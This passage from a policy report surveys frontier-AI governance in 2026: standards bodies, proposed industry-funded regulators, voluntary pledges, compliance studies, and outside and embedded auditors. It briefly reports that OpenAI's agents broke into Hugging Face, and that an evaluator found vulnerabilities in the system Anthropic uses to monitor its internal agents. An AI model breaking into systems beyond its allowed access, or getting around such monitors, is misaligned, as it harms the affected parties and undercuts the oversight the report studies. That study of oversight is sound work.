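| FTC demands | Months, still open | High for demanding evidence; unclear for judging safety claims | 1, if companies supply what they withheld before |
| China's registration | Before each public launch | High on the duty; officials keep wide discretion | 5, mainly on political content |

In the American cases, the government moved fastest where its legal position was weakest, partly because a state legislature has to compromise with the industry before it can act, while Lutnick only needed to sign a letter. The weak legal basis had no visible effect in the June cases, but if a court rules that using a model is not an export, developers will have much less reason to agree to the next request.

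A statute could be both fast and certain, as the EU's power to take interim measures is meant to be. Congress could give the Commerce Department a similar power, require it to state its evidence in writing within a few days, and let the developer appeal to a judge. Such a law would still have allowed the government to stop Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June. But Anthropic would have received the Amazon report with the order, and the department would have had to explain why a demonstration reproducible with Claude Haiku 4.5 was an emergency.

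## Standards bodies and the proposals for an industry-funded regulator

When the Commerce Department and Anthropic argued in June 2026 about how dangerous a jailbreak was, they had no agreed way to measure the danger. A technical standard can provide one, because it is a document that sets out a common way for organisations to do, describe or measure something. Committees of experts write most standards and normally need broad agreement before they publish.

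The 2024 policy brief *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* sorts standards by purpose. The types that matter most to a frontier developer are process standards, which describe how a company should manage its work, and testing standards, which describe how to measure a product.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Companies readily follow standards that make their products work together. A railway with its own track gauge, for example, can't carry other railways' trains. AI models have little need for such standards, according to *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, an Oxford study by Roberts and Ziosi based on 50 interviews with experts. AI safety standards mainly protect people outside the company that bears the cost of following them, so a developer usually needs some further reason to comply.

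A law can give companies a reason to follow a standard without making it compulsory. The EU AI Act's presumption of conformity spares a company that follows a harmonised standard from proving that its own method is good enough. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to a company that finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows a recognised risk framework. California's SB 53 is weaker. It requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards into its safety framework, and a developer could presumably comply by describing very little.

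A big customer can also refuse to buy from suppliers that lack a certificate. Roberts and Ziosi expect this to work less well for AI, because developers sell to so many industries that few customers are powerful enough to insist on one.

In an American negligence case, a court can treat an industry standard as evidence of what reasonable care required. A developer's lawyers therefore have a reason to recommend following one before anything goes wrong. But an undemanding standard could help a careless developer defend itself.

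### What the existing standards require

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that houses CAISI, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Its four headings are govern, map, measure and manage, which roughly mean that a company should make people responsible for risks, work out where its system could cause harm, test for those harms and act on the results. Under the framework, companies should stop when a risk is unacceptable, but they decide for themselves what is unacceptable. The leading developers' safety frameworks follow a similar sequence, but almost any sensible safety policy would, so the resemblance is weak evidence that NIST influenced them.

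ISO and IEC, two private international organisations with national members, published standard 42001 in December 2023. A company that adopts it must write an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and keep improving its procedures. An outside certifier can then inspect these procedures and certify the company. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, so it doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

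Anthropic was certified in January 2025, and Roberts and Ziosi cite it as an early adopter of a standard in a field where adoption is generally low. But Anthropic had published its safety framework in September 2023, three months before the standard came out. The certifier inspected internal procedures, and this access is the first step of influence. Preparing for the inspection may also have improved Anthropic's records, but there is no public sign that the certification process changed a safeguard or a release.

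The European committees CEN and CENELEC write the harmonised standards for the AI Act. In 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, largely because the standards were not ready. Most of those rules were due to apply in August 2026.

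The delay mattered less to frontier developers because the Commission's request did not cover general-purpose models; the Code of Practice supplies the detail for those. The late standards affect a frontier developer mainly when it sells a high-risk system itself, or when a customer building one asks it for documents. Roberts and Ziosi add that the European committees will adopt some ISO/IEC standards directly, but EU researchers found others inadequate for the Act.

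Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and its member companies fund it. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The Forum also publishes guidance on topics such as safety frameworks and tests for dangerous abilities. Roberts and Ziosi found that such guidance often works like a standard in practice. Their interviewees said that OpenAI and some other developers were largely absent from the formal committees and preferred faster-moving groups.

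The Forum hardly counts as an outside body, since the developers fund it. It could still influence a member by passing on what another has learned. For example, a company that hears about a jailbreak from a competitor can fix the vulnerability before attackers use it. This is probably the Forum's most useful work, but members don't publish what they share, so outsiders can't tell how many fixes result from it.

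### Process rules or detailed specifications?

Roberts and Ziosi argue that formal standards bodies should write high-level process rules and leave detailed technical specifications to faster institutions. An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, committees then typically revise it every five years, although they can start sooner.

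Standards take too long to develop to be well suited to detailed tests. AISI measured a 40-fold rise in jailbreaking effort between two models six months apart. A committee that started work on the day the first model came out, and specified how many hours testers should spend attacking a model, would have published its standard between one and two and a half years after the second model made that number obsolete.

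Wider participation can slow the work further. ISO and IEC's joint AI committee has 45 participating countries with one vote each, but one interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Newcomers who could attend only some meetings reopened questions that others had nearly settled. Large technology companies have the staff to keep up, and some place experts on several national committees. One interviewee said that well-paid company representatives spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five.

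The study's central case, fairness in language models, probably makes agreement look harder than it would be for catastrophic risks. An American rule of thumb treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the most favoured group's as a sign of discrimination. An interviewee said a standard based on this rule would be illegal to use in Britain. Countries disagree much less about whether a model should help someone make a biological weapon. The argument about speed still applies, though, because the best way to test for that danger keeps changing.

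China's precise registration tests for chatbots are a partial counterexample. The committee that wrote them worked closely with the regulator, didn't need agreement from 45 countries, and dealt mostly with political content, where the list of forbidden subjects changes slowly. A national body backed by a regulator may therefore be able to write usable tests much faster than ISO.

The Oxford proposal also has a drawback that its argument about speed doesn't address. A process rule can make a company set a risk limit, but the specification determines what the company has to measure and, if there is a pass mark, what counts as failure. If a developer-funded group writes the specification, the formal body gives up control of the part most likely to affect a model's release. Government safety institutes would write it more independently. Roberts and Ziosi suggest them as partners, but describe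 the institutes' links with standards bodies as weak.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy plan, would give the government a larger role in setting standards. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and security and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, as biosafety levels already do for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Developers would no longer choose their own limits. The agencies would publish the levels within six months, which is ambitious for so many institutions.

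### Hassabis's Frontier AI Standards Body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for its member American brokerage firms, inspects them, fines them and can expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA.

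Under the plan, the new body would set and regularly update the benchmarks that decide which models count as frontier. The rules would cover foreign and open models too. At first, developers would voluntarily submit frontier models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* adds that the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

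Axios describes the 30 days as a maximum, but Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes them as a minimum. If they are a maximum, a developer could offer three days and still take part. Even the full 30 days might be tight, because if testers took three and a half weeks to find a flaw, less than a week would remain to fix it and check the repair.

FINRA's authority also depends on compulsory membership, which the voluntary version would lack. The law generally requires a brokerage that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put it out of business. An AI developer expelled from a voluntary body could carry on selling its models. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Kahn's readers that he understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but wanted a precise plan for making the system compulsory.

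American electricity companies provide a precedent for moving from voluntary to compulsory standards. After a large blackout in 1965, they set up a council that wrote voluntary standards for running the power grid. In August 2003 another blackout cut off about 50 million people, and investigators found that companies had violated several of the standards. Congress passed a law in 2005 to make such standards compulsory, and the first binding ones took effect in 2007, after nearly 40 years of voluntary standards. Hassabis wrote that formal rules "could quickly follow" successful tests, but the electricity case suggests that Congress should set a date for them in advance.

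Congress could choose an agency that knows more about AI than the SEC does to oversee an industry-funded AI regulator. Kahn writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has a similar role overseeing the body that writes the electric grid's reliability standards.

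### Amodei's agency and Altman's forum

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted outside tests before release, but proposed different institutions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the three plans.

| Proposal | Model | Who would decide | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | FINRA | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Voluntary tests at first, possibly compulsory later |
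| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A federal agency | Could block a model from the first day |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | A US-led international forum | Could use access to models and markets as leverage |

Amodei's agency would have the most direct influence, because it could delay a release without the developer's agreement. It would need an act of Congress and reliable tests from the start. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that a regulator under White House control is the wrong solution, and that companies need independent standard-setting and auditing. The Fable 5 episode supports that worry about political control, though a right of appeal would reduce it.

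A public agency can also come to depend on the industry. The FAA lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work, because they know the designs best. It did so for Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Amodei's and Hassabis's plans therefore differ less than they appear to, and under either one much depends on whether the public side employs enough experts to question the company's.

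Altman's forum would deal best with a developer that avoids one country's rules by working in another. But IAEA inspectors can count and weigh nuclear material, whereas a developer can copy a model's weights without leaving a physical trace for inspectors to find. The threat to withhold American models would also become less effective as foreign models caught up. A country such as China would have little reason to accept standards from a forum led by its main competitor.

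### The objection about independence

FINRA's critics say that it is too lenient with the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that its fines were too low and that some larger brokerages found an occasional fine cheaper than complying. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which found that FINRA gave no firm its new warning label for high-risk brokers in the first year the label was available, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved one. SLCG advises lawyers in securities cases, so it has some interest in finding misconduct, but that interest doesn't easily explain why FINRA labeled no firms.

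*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) compares an industry-funded AI body to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers paid the agencies to rate their securities, and many highly rated mortgage securities then failed. An AI body would also depend on very few payers. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, but if five developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, one of them could remove a fifth of its budget by leaving.

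Hassabis wants the industry's money because the body would need substantial funds to attract top technical staff and pay for large-scale tests, he writes in a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He also wants independent members to hold a majority on the board. An independent majority helps, but FINRA's public governors outnumber its industry representatives, and complaints about FINRA have continued.

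Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing the work according to who can safely fund it. Only neutral funders would pay for defining "safe", developers could pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. Developers would also promise multi-year funding and access to their models, including internal ones. Access to internal models would close the largest gap in Hassabis's plan, whose tests come just before release and so miss months of internal use.

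A compulsory levy could go further. It would keep the advantage of industry money while removing most of the payers' bargaining power, because a company could not stop paying when it disliked a finding. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of listed companies and required the audited companies to pay for it. An AI levy would also need legislation.

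An independent regulator would still face the measurement problem. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no settled science of frontier testing, and they recommend certifying a developer's processes and monitoring continuously, rather than certifying one model on one day. Their advice fits the Oxford argument and is sensible for most of a developer's work. But someone would still have to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to release, which a certificate for good procedures does not establish.

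### The objection about large firms

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He runs a competitor, but his concern about who writes the rules is reasonable. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and government-relations staff that a complicated certification process needs, while a start-up would have to hire them.

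Supporters can reply that the rules would apply only to the most capable models, and a company that can afford to train one can usually afford to have it tested. This is a good answer for most start-ups, which build on other companies' models, but it depends on where the body sets the threshold. If the three largest developers controlled that decision, they could set the threshold just low enough to burden a rival that was catching up. An independent board should therefore set it, and Hassabis's plan does reserve seats for open-source representatives.

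Smaller firms might also benefit from a recognised test. A hospital that has never heard of a developer might trust its model more if the same body had tested both that model and Google's. Smaller firms would benefit much less if the body charged high fees or let its founders see the tests first.

### From federal oversight to a private plan

The proposal quickly won support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, Elon Musk called it a good starting point, and David Sacks, who had generally opposed technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Within days, the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator along these lines, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Kahn reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan and that the SEC would oversee the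 new body.

The administration drafted an executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also objected, according to 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

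On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to go ahead with a safety body without government oversight. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would support outside tests before release, write rules for incident reports and accredit auditors. According to 李, the working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to join in the first round.

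The plan lacked the features that give FINRA authority over its members. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plan had no federal supervisor and no law requiring developers to join, and that the companies had not specified any enforcement powers. The authority would be closer to a more ambitious Frontier Model Forum. An industry-wide slowdown might also be harder to organise, because competitors that agree to delay products without a legal mandate risk an antitrust case.

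Five days after the report, the White House announced its voluntary accord. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) describes the accord as leaving the policing to the companies. The accord requires developers to hire external auditors by 31 December, but the Standards Authority does not appear to have launched by early December. Developers may therefore have to choose auditors before the authority has decided what qualifies someone to audit a frontier developer.

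## Voluntary pledges and outside auditors: what compliance studies found

The White House accord of September 2026 was the third major set of safety promises that AI developers had made to governments in just over three years. Researchers have checked what companies did about the first two and found gaps that the accord's auditors could help close.

### The pledges of 2023, 2024 and 2026

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them in search of dangerous abilities, and to let outsiders do so too. They also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do.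 Other commitments covered rewards for people who report flaws, ways to recognise AI-generated content, and research on social problems. The promises were to last until regulations covered the same issues. The White House assigned nobody to check whether the companies kept them.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks defining when a risk becomes intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. Other companies joined later.

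The 2026 accord runs to two pages. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside "auditor or evaluator" checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The controls apply during training as well as deployment, so on paper the accord covers part of the period that release rules miss. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed in 2023, are not among the six signatories.

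### Did companies keep the 2023 commitments?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. One indicator is whether a company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal model weights. The researchers searched documents that the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024. A company scored one point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met, and zero for the others.

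The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scores went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a developer-funded industry group. Two indicators concern having a forum or mechanism for sharing information, so membership probably earned some points directly. But the members are also among the largest developers, with the most to publish.

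Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The study's chief weakness is that it measures what companies disclose. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company with excellent security has good reasons to keep the details secret. Some of the 11 also do little model development, so they had few weights to protect. The 17% average is therefore strong evidence that outsiders had almost no information about this promise, but much weaker evidence of how many companies broke it.

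A high score doesn't show that the pledge changed anything either. OpenAI hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and promised to do this kind of testing four months later. Wang and colleagues recommend that, after about six months, companies report what they did about each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

### What the safety frameworks promise

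The Seoul pledge is more likely to have changed what developers disclose. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first in February 2025, the month of the pledge's deadline. Because these companies had different commercial plans but published in the same month, the pledge probably determined at least the timing.

The contents of the frameworks are less impressive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, grades 12 developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, which the researchers adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them.

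Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%. That figure is more useful than the ranking, because a developer can't easily call a commitment unrealistic when a competitor has already made it. The remaining 46 points may partly reflect how young the field is, since nobody has decades of AI accidents to learn from.

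All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity, or wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so one company's decision to release a dangerous model could loosen the limits at another. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

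The study's main weakness is that it grades documents, not behaviour, so a careless company with a detailed framework would outscore a careful one with a short framework. Companies also get credit for including a commitment, whatever its quality, and the grades depend on the graders' judgement. One of the graders, Siméon Campos, also led the work on which the criteria are based. A different benchmark could easily have given higher percentages, but the frameworks' wording would still be vague.

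### Unannounced changes

Developers can also rewrite their frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected 43 versions and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, who had to act, what triggered the action, or whether the company "must" or "may" do something. Zhu then checked whether the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, disclosed each material change.

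Suppose a company makes ten material changes. Its changelog describes four clearly, mentions the subject of three without saying how the rules changed, and omits the other three. Zhu's lenient measure counts only the omissions, so 30% of the changes are silent. The strict measure also counts the vague mentions, which raises the figure to 60%.

The actual results were close to this example, with 30% of changes silent on the lenient measure and 64% on the strict one. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers were less open about these, leaving 70% of them silent on the strict measure, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

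Readers could find many of these changes, but not all, by carefully comparing the old and new texts. Developers changed the text of nine files but kept the same web address or version label. Anthropic withdrew three earlier versions of a separate compliance framework and left only a changelog describing them, so readers cannot check its accuracy.

The study's chief weakness is its coding. A Claude model made the first pass, and Zhu then individually reviewed 244 of the 710 entries. No second person coded the entries independently. Three further runs of the same model mostly agreed, but they could all have made the same mistake. Zhu's review makes a bias against developers less likely, because it changed 46 entries from silent to partly announced. However, Zhu counted a change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as a weakening, which may have raised the 75% figure. Weakening a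 commitment may also be sensible, for instance if a company drops a test that no longer provides useful information.

These findings show a gap in California's SB 53, which requires developers to justify a material change but lets them explain the revision in general terms without listing what changed. Zhu proposes requiring a list as well. This would take very little effort, since Anthropic has published a marked-up copy with every revision of its main framework from version 2.2 onward. In one such revision, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, two of which would otherwise have counted as silent under the strict measure.

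### What readers cannot check from outside

All three studies rely on published documents, because checking whether a company has published something is much easier than checking whether it has kept a promise. Anyone could see whether Meta had published a framework by the end of February 2025, but finding out whether it ran the framework's tests on an unreleased model and acted on the results requires access to the company.

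Two versions of one Anthropic report show how much this access can matter. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version, from August 2026, that AI was speeding up its work a great deal, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible.

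METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Readers with only the public report would have found it hard to question Anthropic's judgement on this point.

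### How an outside audit would work

An audit gives someone outside the company access to non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as using that information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

The auditor would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The audit would cover the whole company, including internal deployment and how managers make safety decisions. An auditor who tested only the finished product would miss an AI agent with too much access to the company's own computers.

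Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that evaluators should also examine particular uses of a model. A model may need no independent check when it drafts emails but might need one when it screens job applicants. They also argue that a finding should not carry over to a new version or a different setting without another review. A hospital could therefore learn something about OpenAI's controls from an audit of the company, but it would still need to check its own use of the model.

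Depending on the audit's scope, the auditor might need access to the model's internals, training records, data on computing use and minutes of safety decisions, as well as interviews with staff. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit has established. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors take much of the company's information on trust. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more access and relies less on what the company says. At level 4, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

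An auditor can compare a company's conduct with its own promises, the law, or the industry's best practice. The first comparison is the easiest to make and the easiest for the company to pass. If the promise is only that the company "may consider" a pause, the company can keep it by considering one briefly and then continuing its work. Better audits therefore depend partly on better frameworks, or on auditors who may apply their own criteria.

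The company gets a chance to correct factual errors in the auditor's report. The full report then goes to the board, the executives and sometimes regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold and to expire when those conditions are no longer met, because a large update could make a report misleading within days.

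### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, normally in its offices, with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that nuclear power, banking and drug manufacturing already have on-site inspection, and describes two early trials in AI.

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to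 AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Both trials gave outsiders new access, which is the first step toward influence. The vulnerabilities found in March also gave Anthropic specific problems to fix, which a review of its published framework could not have done.

METR's next assessment at Anthropic was larger, occupying the equivalent of two and a half full-time people between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing, staff and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3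 times as fast.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and said it redacted this evidence because it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and its contract allowed it to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

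Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. This protection is valuable, but a reader who sees a conclusion without most of the evidence still has to trust METR.

### When the developer picks its own auditor

Today a developer usually decides who evaluates it, what they examine, when they start and what they may publish. Kalkar and colleagues argue that this is true whether the company pays the evaluators or just invites them. A company that dislikes a report can choose another evaluator next time, and an evaluator that knows this may soften its findings without being asked. The evaluator could also agree to a scope so narrow that its report is accurate but leaves out the main danger.

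This pressure doesn't always seem to work. METR questioned Anthropic's judgement about a threshold and drew attention to the redactions, even though Anthropic could decline to invite it back. But METR is a nonprofit that took no fee, and it would be risky to expect the same from a firm that needs the contract.

Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement, so that developers cannot shop around for the least demanding auditor. Under the proposed rules, auditors would also have to disclose financial ties, and staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. These rules would make an obvious conflict of interest harder to hide, but the developer would still choose its auditor.

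A second proposal is an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It could withdraw accreditation from firms that do poor work, which would give auditors a reason not to go easy on clients. But the overseer would need access to the evidence behind an audit, not just the redacted report that everyone else sees.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay evaluators through a fund rather than directly. This addresses evaluators' fear of losing a client more directly than a disclosure rule does, especially if someone other than the developer also assigns the evaluator. It does not address access, so even a fully independent evaluator could still wait a month for a password.

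Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators whatever access they request unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months and say whether any redaction affects their conclusions. They would take serious unresolved concerns to the board and, if that failed, eventually to a government body. METR's October assessment already met the condition on redactions, and readers at least learned how much was missing. But unless a law or an enforceable contract backs these rules, the developer can end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

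American legislators have begun to write such laws. Kalkar and colleagues list several measures that deal with parts of the problem:

| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Passed September 2026 | Sets up official recognition for verification organisations, but doesn't make developers use them |
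| California AB 1405 | Companion to SB 813 | Makes AI auditors register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Lets the state select up to five organisations for a pilot |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, July 2026 | Would require an assessment every six months by an organisation licensed through the Commerce Department |

Illinois has gone furthest among the states because it will require large developers to be audited. But the law requires the developer to "retain" a third party, so the developer still appears to choose its auditor. California will decide which auditors are qualified but will not require developers to hire one. The federal bill would require an assessment by a licensed assessor, which looks like the better design, provided that the licence comes with rights of access and the developer cannot simply pick the most lenient licence holder.

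### What the accord leaves open

The accord requires none of these protections. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another audit firm makes a similar argument and warns that careless auditors could undercut careful ones. Both firms would gain from rules that favour established auditors, but the accord does leave these questions open.

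The order of the deadlines is another problem. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report, each company is to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. The minimum standards for its internal controls are due only a month later. Because these standards are "internal", the wording allows a company to hire its auditor first and then write the rules that the auditor will check. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January. Stan adds that no date has been set for the auditors to finish, and the accord's own reporting goes to the board, not to the public.

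Anthropic appears to be the only signatory that had publicly named its evaluators by early December. The other five still had until the end of December. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic listed METR, Accenture and SecureBio and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised evaluators employee-like access, but OpenAI did not appear to have publicly named any.

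Accenture is a harder case than METR. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it benefits commercially when they trust the models. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding.

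The accord did little to bring about these appointments. METR began its assessment seven weeks before the companies signed, and Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership 11 days before. Illinois had also given large developers an earlier reason to look for an auditor by 2028. Appointments at Meta or Nvidia would be better evidence of the accord's influence, because Charnock and colleagues do not name either among the companies whose chief executives had promised or backed embedded evaluators.

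## Professional bodies and the norms of AI researchers

The researchers and engineers who build a developer's models work there every day, so they often learn of a problem before an outside auditor, who may spend a few weeks at the company. If they felt bound to put professional rules above their employer's instructions, a professional body could influence the company through them.

The strongest professional bodies decide who may enter the profession, write its code of conduct, discipline people who break it, and can end someone's right to practise, sometimes with a court's approval. *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) calls an occupation organised like this a statutory profession, because legislation backs its rules.

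The power to end a career gives the other three most of their force. If an engineer refuses a task by citing a voluntary code, the manager can give it to a colleague. But if the law reserves the task for licensed people, and any of them could lose their licence for doing it, the colleague has the same reason to refuse.

### What the ACM, IEEE and BCS can do

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is the world's largest computing society, with about 100,000 members, according to *Practical Cybersecurity Ethics* (2023). The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) covers engineering more widely, and BCS is Britain's chartered institute for IT. All three have a code and can discipline members who break it. None of them decides who may build a frontier model, and an engineer at OpenAI or Google DeepMind doesn't need to belong to any of them, so someone expelled from the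 ACM can keep working there.

In 2022, the ACM's enforcement procedures allowed penalties ranging from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, including bans from its conferences and publications. A publication ban could badly damage an academic's career, but it matters much less to an engineer whose employer keeps the work secret. Complaints normally had to arrive within 180 days of the violation, although the chair of the ethics committee could accept later ones. Outsiders may not hear about misconduct inside a secretive company until long after the deadline.

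The ACM also receives very few complaints under its code. Communications of the ACM reported five to ten a year between 2018 and early 2023, of which two to five fell within the code's scope and came with enough evidence to investigate. The ACM's publications board received about 100 complaints a year over the same period, so the society mainly polices its own journals and events. Because it keeps most proceedings confidential, a case about a frontier developer could have gone unnoticed. But so few investigations among 100,000 members are unlikely to deter anyone.

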